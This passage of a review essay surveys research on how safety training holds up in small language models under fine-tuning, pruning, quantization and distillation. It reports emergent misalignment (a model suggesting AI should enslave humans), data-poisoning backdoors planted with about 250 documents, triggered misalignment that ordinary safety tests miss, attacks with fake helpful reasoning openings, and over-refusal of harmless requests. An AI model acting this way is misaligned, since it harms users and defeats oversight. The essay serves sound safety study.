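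Hossain and colleagues also ran preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. These models reached harmfulness scores of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 for 8-billion-parameter models from the same families. Every model in the study lost most of its protection under at least one method, so small models have at most a slight advantage against deliberate tampering.

### Harmless fine-tuning at several sizes

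Most people who adapt a small model don't mean to make it unsafe, so the effect of harmless data matters more to them. Cao and colleagues fine-tuned seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless data sets, three times each, and also tested a mixture-of-experts model. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

| Model | Compliance before fine-tuning | Versions with weakened refusals | Compliance in those versions |
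|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3% to 33.7% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2% to 35.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2% to 21.9% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0% to 59.0% |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2% to 91.7% |

The largest Qwen3 model lost refusals as often as the smallest, but it lost fewer in total. This is the opposite of what Ji and colleagues found with contrary data. The three models with 8 billion parameters differ from one another more than the three Qwen3 models do, so family matters more than size here. Chance also matters, since runs that differed only in their random seed ended up a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26.

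Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied much smaller models in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They used two models from each of three families, one with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters and one with 3 to 4 billion. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 harmless examples, in English or one of eight other languages, and then tested it with 440 harmful requests.

The smallest models generally changed most. After fine-tuning in English, the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with 65.5% of harmful requests in English, up from 30.2%, and after fine-tuning in Hindi it complied with 76.8%. The 4-billion-parameter version barely changed after fine-tuning in English, but after fine-tuning in Portuguese it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, an increase that someone testing only in English would have missed.

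Whether fine-tuning raised or lowered compliance with harmful requests varied by model family. Compliance in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 rose from 34.5% to 38.4% after fine-tuning in English. In the smallest Qwen3 model, it fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, but compliance with harmless requests fell too, which suggests that the model was deteriorating. In a smaller follow-up, compliance rose in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and fell in Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Cao and colleagues used different training data and a different test and found increases in Qwen models of those sizes, so the direction of the effect can also depend on the setup.

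Studies also disagree on whether further training makes small models forget more in general. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that smaller models lost up to 80% of their pre-training progress, while larger ones kept more. But *RL's Razor* (2025) found the same trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old abilities in Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. *CapTrack* (2026) found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting across most abilities. None of these results concerns refusals specifically.

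### What the model still knows

A model that stops refusing may have lost the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them without refusing the harmful ones. For each original model, Cao and colleagues fitted a simple formula that uses the model's internal signals to separate the two kinds of request. They then applied that formula, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions.

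At the last token of the request, the formula still separated the two kinds almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. A few tokens later, just before the model begins its reply, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. This shows that fine-tuning had not erased the distinction at the earlier point, though it doesn't prove that the models use it there.

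Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, reached a similar conclusion with different methods. Fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples raised attack success from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. When they copied internal signals between a model and its fine-tuned version, the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused. A few safety examples restored the refusals, which suggests the model had not forgotten what counts as harmful.

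These findings weaken the case for small models even without a comparison of sizes. That case rests on the assumption that a refusal based on a principle will last longer than one based on memorized examples. But the models in these experiments kept something like the principle and stopped refusing anyway. Even if limited capacity forced a small model to learn the right distinction, further training could break the connection between that distinction and its replies. However, Cao and colleagues tested no model below 8 billion parameters, and a very small model might lose the distinction too.

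### What to expect from a small model

Safety training may last slightly longer in small models when further training works against it, but the difference partly reflects their poorer answers. Under harmless fine-tuning, the kind most users do, the very smallest models tend to be the least stable. A developer who wants durable refusals would therefore gain little by choosing a smaller model, and the choice of model family could easily matter more.

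Testing the adapted model is more useful than relying on its size. *Lost in Refusal* recommends repeating the safety tests after any harmless fine-tuning, in every language the model will serve, including languages absent from the new data. It also suggests adding copies of a few dozen of the original model's refusals to the training examples, then checking whether the model has started refusing harmless requests.

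## What narrow harmful training does to small and large models

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad example is a good test of the argument from limited capacity, because two very different rules fit such examples equally well. Suppose someone fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of requests for code, each answered with code that has a hidden security flaw. The model could learn to write flawed code when asked for code and otherwise behave as before. Or it could learn a broad disposition to harm the people it talks to, which would affect its answers on every subject, including money and health.

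For a model that can already tell harmful answers from helpful ones, a broad rule to give harmful answers is probably shorter than a narrow one, which must also specify when it applies. If limited capacity pushes models towards short, general rules, small models should extend the harmful behavior to more situations than large ones do, just as they were supposed to generalize good values. If small models instead rely on surface patterns, the harmful behavior should appear mainly on inputs that resemble the training examples.

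### The discovery of emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models sometimes learn the broad rule. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks with insecure answers. According to Nature Asia, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. In some of these answers, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. They called this broad harmful behavior after training on one narrow kind of bad example *emergent misalignment*.

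Bad examples unrelated to code can also produce the effect. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a study from Imperial College London in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations all produced the effect at higher rates than insecure code did.

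A model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers to harmless questions, but it may still refuse harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is different from the loss of refusals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the GPT-4o experiment. The model trained on insecure code refused 98.1% of a standard set of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for one trained on secure code.

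The 20% figure is probably too high as a general estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that Betley and colleagues picked those eight questions after seeing which ones gave interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

### The largest comparison of sizes

Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned twelve open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code. They planned two runs for each model and trained matching versions on secure code. Every version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and an AI judge scored the results from 0 to 10, with 10 for a fully aligned answer. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The DeepSeek-V3.1 version trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the one trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

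Fine-tuning on any code can change a model's answers, so the gap between the average scores of the secure and insecure versions measures the harm from the insecure code itself. The table gives this gap for seven of the twelve models. A positive number means the insecure version was more harmful.

| Model | Parameters | Gap, first run | Gap, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
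| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only the top two models in the table became significantly more harmful in both runs, while three others did in one run. Models with 8 billion parameters or fewer had gaps close to zero. With GPT-4o included at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the gap was 0.67.

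The researchers then trained twelve models on reckless medical advice. All twelve became misaligned, including the small ones, and the correlation between size and misalignment rose to 0.90. Some of this misalignment may not have been broad, because many of the test sentences, like the medical advice, concern safety and harm to people.

Both correlations contradict the prediction from limited capacity, since the harm spread more in the larger models. However, the evidence on code comes from only 13 models, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o might account for most of the correlation. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models also differ a great deal, so size is not the only influence. The researchers set each open model's learning rate separately, using a rule of thumb, which complicates the comparison because the learning rate can strongly affect how far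 the harm spreads.

Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

### Narrow habit first, broad harm later

Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each open model during training to see when the harm appeared. In the code-training runs that led to misalignment, the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before their answers to other prompts became significantly more harmful. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached that level after 8 of 40 training steps, and the gap then grew sharply. The broad behavior appeared after the model had mostly learned its training task, as the rule does in grokking.

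All the models in this analysis had at least 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what small models learn first. But a large model can learn the narrow habit without the broad disposition, at least for a while, so a developer can stop training before the disposition appears. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping in time avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

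Early stopping worked much less well for medical advice. Misalignment appeared, on average, 39% of the way through training, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned.

### Studies that found no clear effect of size

Craig Dickson (2025) found the opposite trend among models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, with larger models less misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the correlation was fairly strong (0.63) but not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and that the study had only about an even chance of detecting a real effect.

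Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as half a billion parameters by training them on bad advice instead of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment & Realignment* also reports severe misalignment in smaller open models after training on dangerous medical advice. Emergent misalignment therefore does not require a model with anywhere near 200 billion parameters.

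The broadest recent test is in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen data sets, then measured eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the same subject area as the training data. To compare behaviors that were already common with ones that were rare, they used this formula:

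shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 0% to 20% and a rise from 50% to 60% both count as a shift of 0.2, because each covers a fifth of the possible increase. The table shows the shifts averaged over the behaviors and data sets. The last column shows how fine-tuning changed the share of replies that made sense.

| Model | Parameters | Average shift | Change in coherent replies |
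|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 | −23 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 | −11 points |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 | −27 points |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 | −14 points |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 | −17 points |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 | −13 points |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 | −1 point |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 | 0 points |

Domingues and colleagues conclude that there is no clear relationship with size. Comparisons within families support this, since the two Gemma 3 models tied and the smaller Qwen3 model shifted slightly more than the larger one. The zero for Qwen3.8 may have a technical cause, because its design differs from the others' and the fine-tuning adapters left a large part of the network unchanged.

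The study used only one training run for each combination of model and data set. In the comparison by Schreiber and Goldstein, two runs of the same model on the same data could differ by more than a point on a ten-point scale, so small differences in this table may be due to chance.

### Why the studies disagree

The results disagree less when we compare models in the same size range. Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters, and Dickson tested none above 32 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment from insecure code only above 200 billion. All three results would fit a weak trend, or none, among small and medium models and a stronger effect in very large ones. But researchers have tested only a few models that large in this way, and those models differ in many ways besides size.

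The choice of training data also matters. After training on insecure code, the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested gave almost no misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest one reason in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They rewrote training sets so that the same content appeared either as advice and ordinary chat or as code. The code versions produced 52.5% less misalignment on average, apparently because chat examples look more like the test questions.

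Li and colleagues could also predict where the harm would spread. Before fine-tuning, they compared the original model's internal signals for each test question with its signals for the training prompts. The less similar these signals were, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be (an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm). This held for insecure code and for bad advice, in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. The learned disposition is therefore broad but limited. A small model might group questions differently from a large one, which would change how far the harm spreads, but the study did not compare sizes in this way.

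An apparent effect of model size could come from how thoroughly each model learned the bad examples. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that models usually became more broadly misaligned as their loss on the narrow training data fell. Larger models often learn more from each example, so after the same number of examples, a larger model may be more misaligned because it has learned the data better. A smaller one might catch up with longer training or a higher learning rate. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare models that had learned the narrow task equally well.

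Misalignment is also harder to judge in small models. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, describe a reply that a judge marked as misaligned although the model only lacked knowledge about electrical outlets. Fine-tuning can make such errors more common. Ministral 3 had the largest shift in the study by Domingues and colleagues but also lost nearly 7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. The researchers left incoherent replies out of the behavior scores, which removes the worst of this problem but leaves some models scored on a much smaller share of their answers.

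Differences in the length of training answers can mislead researchers about what a model has learned. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the harmful answers, and the second round of risky advice did not bring them back. The recovery seemed lasting, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. The study did reproduce emergent misalignment, so it doesn't show that the effect is unreal. It used only one model, so it could not test whether size matters.

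The conflicting results for Qwen3 show how much these choices matter. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by James Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data led to misalignment in about 42% of answers from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and at most 9% from the 8-billion-parameter one. In the newer study, the 8-billion model was slightly worse than the larger one on average across thirteen data sets. Because the order of the two models reversed between studies, neither result is a reliable basis for a claim about size.

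### Why the broad rule can be easier to learn

If limited capacity doesn't push models towards the broad solution, something else must. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the broad and narrow solutions directly. According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and Turner's team found that models reach the broad one much more easily, and that it does better on measures of efficiency and stability.

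Varma and colleagues' explanation of grokking also involved efficiency, which meant giving confident answers with small weights. Training could favor efficient solutions here too. A model has already learned ways of producing harmful answers from its pre-training text, and strengthening them everywhere may take a smaller change than strengthening them only for code. If so, training would favor the broad rule even in a large model with plenty of capacity to learn the narrow habit.

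Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They wanted a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but was clearly less misaligned elsewhere. They found none, which fits the idea that training strongly favors the broad solution. They tested only one model and one data set, so there might still be a narrower solution that these schedules did not reach.

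Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, identified a small set of weights that contributed to the broad harm and set them to zero before fine-tuning the models on bad advice. The models still learned to give the bad advice, but gave far fewer harmful answers on other subjects. Removing weights identified from one kind of bad advice often reduced the spread of harm to other subjects from another kind, so different kinds of bad advice partly rely on the same weights.

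This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues, who found no general "direction" of misalignment in models' internal signals. The choice of data probably explains the difference. Orgad and colleagues used medical, financial and sports advice, all in the same conversational form. Li and colleagues also found very similar directions for medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1), but almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. There may be several broad dispositions, each covering a family of similar examples.

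Size did matter in a related experiment by Orgad and colleagues. They located the weights that models use to comply with harmful requests, a different set from those behind emergent misalignment. The larger the model, the less its other abilities suffered when they removed the compliance weights. This suggests that small models use the same weights for more purposes, as we would expect if their capacity is limited. In this case, the sharing is a disadvantage for safety, because it makes harmful behavior harder to remove without damaging useful behavior.

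### Whether small models can hold a hidden exception

A *backdoor* makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears. Unlike a disposition that spreads, it requires the model to keep its general behavior and store an exception. If small models lacked the capacity to store exceptions, backdoors should be harder to plant in them.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and trained each version three times. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 such documents, but did not work with 100.

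The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The backdoor's success depended on the number of documents rather than their share of the data. Models of every size learned the backdoor at about the same point in training.

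Limited capacity gives so little protection because a trigger phrase takes up a tiny fraction of it. A 20-character phrase needs at most 160 bits at 8 bits per character, while the smallest model can store more than 2 billion bits at 3.6 bits per parameter. The model also doesn't have to memorize specific gibberish, since any random tokens will do.

This may be compatible with the finding by Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues that small models fail to learn rare tasks, because those tasks required a model to work out a hidden order or sum from many examples. A backdoor of this kind connects one distinctive phrase to one simple change in behavior. Ordinary text rarely contains the phrase, so it is less likely to disturb that connection. Small models may therefore fail to learn rare rules that are hard to work out but still keep rare exceptions that are easy to store. That combination would be bad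 for safety, though no one has tested both in the same models.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate size, because the larger models also trained on more clean text. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the backdoor from fewer examples but the extra clean text slightly weakens it, so the two effects may offset each other. When they changed the amount of clean text for the two smallest sizes, the results stayed similar, so neither effect is likely to be large in this range. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and found that the number of harmful examples mattered far more than their share of the training data.

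Small models may lose backdoors more easily than large ones. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. However, that study did not introduce the backdoors during pre-training, and other evidence is inconclusive. When Souly and colleagues further trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had introduced it.

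### How other examples decide between a rule and an exception

Clean data can also have the reverse effect. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. They fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each marked with a white patch and mislabeled as 7, along with correctly labeled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network classified only 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labeled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%.

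From the wrongly labeled pictures alone, the network could learn either that these digits now count as 7 or that anything with the patch does. The clean pictures rule out the first possibility. Clarke and colleagues think that something similar happens in language models, and that without contrasting examples, a model tends to connect the unusual behavior with the whole task because the task is much more prominent in the prompt than the trigger.

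Researchers tested two small language models, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In one experiment, they trained the models on 600 examples in which users named Michael asked for a bird and received a name that went out of use long ago. The models then wrote like someone from the 19th century in at most 10% of their replies to other questions from Michael. Adding 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names raised that share to 72% for Qwen3 and 77% for Gemma 3. The models rarely wrote this way for users with other names. The AI judge was lenient, so the percentages may be too high, but the increase is very large.

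Harmful behavior followed the same pattern, but less strongly. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3 on examples of cheating on simple tasks, under a special instruction that asked only for a passing grade. When the model was given that instruction with unrelated questions, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, not much more than the 4.3% before training. The rate reached 15.7% when they mixed in training examples of honest answers given under an ordinary instruction. Under the ordinary instruction, the rate stayed at about 4%, so a normal safety test would not have detected the change.

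In another of their experiments, training on risky financial advice made a model misaligned whether or not a trigger was present. When the researchers added a trigger to the risky examples and mixed in general instructions, the model was misaligned only when the trigger appeared. A model with 8 billion parameters or fewer could thus learn to be misaligned in general or only when triggered, depending on what else was in its training data.

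The study doesn't show how this changes with size, since its two language models come from different families and neither is large. But it suggests a way to improve safety data for models of any size. A developer could include harmless questions about weapons and harmful requests that never name one, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse whenever a weapon is mentioned. These examples would give the model direct evidence against that shortcut, which limiting its capacity does not.

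It also makes harmful data harder to find. A developer might test a suspicious batch of examples by training a model on that batch alone and see almost no effect. The same batch could still create a backdoor when mixed with the rest of the training data.

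## Small models made from large ones

The argument from limited capacity assumes that a model is small throughout its training. But many small models in use come from larger ones. Developers may distill a large model into a small one, *prune* it by removing weights, or *quantize* it by storing each weight in fewer bits. In each case a model with more capacity did much of the learning, so limited capacity may have had little effect on what the small model learned.

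### How the three methods work

In distillation, the larger model is the *teacher* and the smaller one the *student*. In the simplest version, the teacher writes answers to many prompts, and the developer trains the student on them like any other text. In another version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, give the usual formula for these targets:

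target for token i = e^(zᵢ/T) ÷ (sum of e^(zⱼ/T) over all tokens j)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's score for token i, and T is a "temperature" that evens out the probabilities as it rises. Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their targets are about 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student learns more about which less likely tokens were nearly right.

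A distilled model (the student) has the same capacity as any other model of its size, but it is trained on the outputs of a larger model (the teacher). The student doesn't have to work out a rule from scattered, noisy examples, because the teacher has already found it and applies it fairly consistently. If the student then does well on new cases, this may be because of the teacher's larger capacity rather than the student's own limited capacity.

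Pruning sets the least important weights of a network to zero. A common method called Wanda scores each weight like this:

importance = size of the weight × typical size of the input it multiplies

A weight of 0.5 on an input of about 0.1 scores 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of about 2 scores 0.2. Wanda would remove the larger weight first because its score is lower. It measures the inputs by running sample text through the model, so the choice of text affects which weights it removes.

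Pruning reduces a network's capacity by removing part of it, but only after the network has done most or all of its learning. The network therefore had plenty of room to memorize while it trained. Developers work in this order because networks that started out compact had not matched the accuracy of networks that started with excess capacity and lost it later, according to *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019).

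Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it:

stored weight = s × (weight ÷ s, rounded to a whole number)

With a step size s of 0.1, a weight of 0.437 becomes 0.4. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values. Since models in the capacity experiments store at most about 4 bits per parameter, 4-bit weights could in principle hold nearly everything a full model has learned. In practice, rounding may destroy some of that information, because training did not arrange it to survive rounding.

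### Rare cases go first

Hooker and colleagues studied what image-recognition networks lose when compressed, training 30 networks at each level of pruning. On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the loss was uneven. Accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. Quantizing to 8 bits had this effect on 119 classes.

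Networks pruned by 90% typically gave a different answer from the unpruned ones on about 10% of the test pictures. These pictures were also hard for the unpruned networks, which got only 40% of a sample of them right. Eighty-five people judged that 44% of such pictures required a fine distinction, such as rock crab against fiddler crab, compared with 9% of other pictures. About 20% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, so part of what the networks lost was noise in the labels. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression does the most harm on infrequent cases.

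More recently, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) reported the same pattern in medical images, with accuracy on rarer diseases generally falling earlier and further whichever pruning method the researchers used. Its explanation is that training gives a network enough examples of common diseases to develop several overlapping ways of recognizing them, but the network relies on fewer weights to recognize rare ones.

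A network that is small from the start often fails to learn rare tasks, and a pruned one tends to forget them. Neither training a small network nor pruning a large one makes it more likely to have a rule that covers unusual cases. If pruning affects refusals as it affects image classes, it would first damage refusals of unusual harmful requests, and a safety test made up of common requests could miss the damage.

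### Refusals after pruning

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, an early broad comparison of compressed language models, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression methods to three models. Quantizing to 4 bits preserved the models' trustworthiness, while removing half the weights reduced it significantly. Moderate quantization improved some results on ethics and fairness, but quantizing to 3 bits substantially reduced trustworthiness.

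Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured refusals after removing half the weights of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On plain harmful requests, the attack success rate for Llama 2 rose from 16% to 60% when they removed the smallest weights, but only to 17% when they used Wanda, another pruning method.

Wanda did more damage when the researchers added hostile text to the requests, and the amount depended on the sample text. When the sample was ordinary instructions, attack success rose from 9% to 24% for Llama 2 and from 1% to 13% for Llama 3. When it was harmful requests and refusals, attack success rose only to 13% for Llama 2 and 4% for Llama 3. Pruning left the same number of weights in both cases. The test used 100 requests and counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success,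 so small differences are weak evidence.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. When Llama 3.2 1B lost two of its 16 layers, its accuracy at calling software tools fell from 54% to zero, and its accuracy on math word problems fell from 47% to about 3%. These abilities may have failed first because a single wrong step ruins the answer, as the tasks are not necessarily rare in training. Across the four models, refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 66% to 97% before layers were removed and from 29% to 51% afterward.

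The researchers then retrained each pruned model on answers written by the original, a form of distillation. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of harmful requests and 51% of harmless ones that sound harmful. After retraining on equal amounts of six kinds of data, including safety examples, the pruned version again refused harmful requests, but it was also overly cautious again, refusing 59% of the harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture without safety examples, it refused 50% of the harmful requests and 6% of the harmless ones. Both versions were missing the same layers and trained on a million tokens, so the difference came from the choice of examples.

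Pruned models sometimes do better than the originals. Dhoka and colleagues retrained a pruned Qwen model, using the most data for the abilities that pruning had damaged most. The retrained model refused only 9% of the harmless requests, and its combined score for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was 9% higher than the original's. Retraining probably caused the improvement, since pruning alone had lowered the combined score by a fifth.

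Lin and colleagues found some gains from pruning without retraining. In Qwen2.5-7B, one method raised the privacy score from 41.5% to 44.2%, and another raised the ethics score from 83.8% to 84.4%, but both lowered robustness to altered inputs by 6 to 8 points. The harshest pruning of Llama 3.1 8B doubled its fairness score to 72% but lowered its ethics score from 81% to 60%. A model that has lost much of its ability may score as fair because it no longer expresses clear preferences.

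### Refusals after quantization

Quantization matters most in practice, because people routinely use it to run models on laptops and phones. Two studies from 2026 found very different effects on refusals.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight chat models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. The researchers corrected the automatic scores using a sample of replies labeled by two people. On average, storing the weights in 4 bits instead of 16 lowered refusals from 63.6% to 60.0% and raised harmful compliance from 28.0% to 30.6%. The correction assumes that the automatic scoring makes the same errors at both precisions. If the scoring was off by a further 2.6 points at 4 bits, the true rise in harmful compliance could be zero or twice as large.

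Storing the weights in 8 bits made the models refuse slightly more often on average. It also made individual replies less stable. For the largest model, changing only the order of the requests altered whether 35 of the 520 replies counted as refusals.

The small averages hide large changes in individual models. The table shows the effect of 4-bit quantization in percentage points, measured with automatic judges.

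| Model | Change in refusals of harmful requests | Change in refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 360 million | −9.8 | −7.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | +1.0 | +22.4 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | −6.2 | not significant |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | −0.4 | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | −0.8 | −15.2 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | −18.5 | not significant |

The larger of the two Qwen models improved, because it refused fewer harmless requests and still refused almost all the harmful ones it had refused before. The smaller one became much worse. Averaged over all eight models, the refusal rate for harmless requests barely changed, from 18.6% to 19.1%.

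*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) found far greater losses. Eleven models were quantized to 4 bits with two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In seven of them, refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality held steady or improved, so a developer who tested only quality would have missed the loss. Llama 3.2 1B lost 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ, while the 3B version lost 23 and 21.

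At 4 bits, Llama 3.2 1B thus kept its refusals in one study but lost most of them in the other. The studies judged replies differently, but Kadadekar's own results suggest that the quantization method also matters. With a third format, GGUF, no model's refusal rate moved by more than 2.7 points at the common 4-bit setting, according to an AI judge. By the same judge's ratings, refusal rates changed by up to 57 points with AWQ and 51 with GPTQ.

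AWQ and GPTQ round a model's weights, using sample text to estimate which rounding errors matter most. If the sample contains few refusals, they may preserve the weights used for ordinary text more accurately than those used for refusals. This would resemble what Chhabra and Khalili found when they changed the sample text for pruning, but Kadadekar did not test for it.

These results also cast doubt on one explanation of why quantization usually harms safety less than pruning does. Chhabra and Khalili compared the internal direction associated with refusal before and after compression. The similarity, where 1 means identical, was at least 0.99 in quantized models and ranged from 0.34 to 0.90 in pruned ones. They concluded that quantized models stay safer because they keep this direction. But Kadadekar found a similarity above 0.97 in every quantized model examined, including ones that had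 stopped refusing most harmful requests. As with fine-tuning, a model can apparently keep its internal signal of harm and still lose the behavior that depends on it.

### What a small model can learn from a larger one

Distillation can transfer a teacher model's skills without its caution. DeepSeek trained several existing Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by its large model R1. In a comparison of 32 released models, Li and colleagues tested some of these distilled models with harmful requests followed by a made-up opening of a helpful chain of thought. The attack's success rate against Llama 3.1 70B rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% after.

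That model has 70 billion parameters, and distillation did not change its size, so a lack of capacity did not cause the loss of safety. A more likely reason is that the new training data taught reasoning and contained too little about safety. The scoring may exaggerate the loss, because a reply counted as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful, and the original model wrote no separate reasoning. Distillation had the opposite effect on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, making it more resistant to the same attack.

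Small models also have trouble learning from long demonstrations. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did not consistently benefit from long chains of reasoning or from the largest teachers. They learned more from short, simple chains. Mixing long chains with short ones, or examples from large teachers with examples from smaller ones, worked better than using either kind alone. This fits poorly with the argument from limited capacity, since a long chain shows a method in full and small models should be the most inclined to learn it. The method used to shorten reasoning may also affect safety. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) found that the damage to trustworthiness depended strongly on that method, and that shorter reasoning did not always cause damage.

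Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used distillation in *EASE* to teach safety to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They gave a teacher model 10,000 harmful requests, each with a written policy for that kind of harm, and the teacher reasoned about the policy before answering. After discarding harmful answers, they trained the student on the request, the reasoning and the answer but left out the policy, so the student had to learn to apply it without seeing it.

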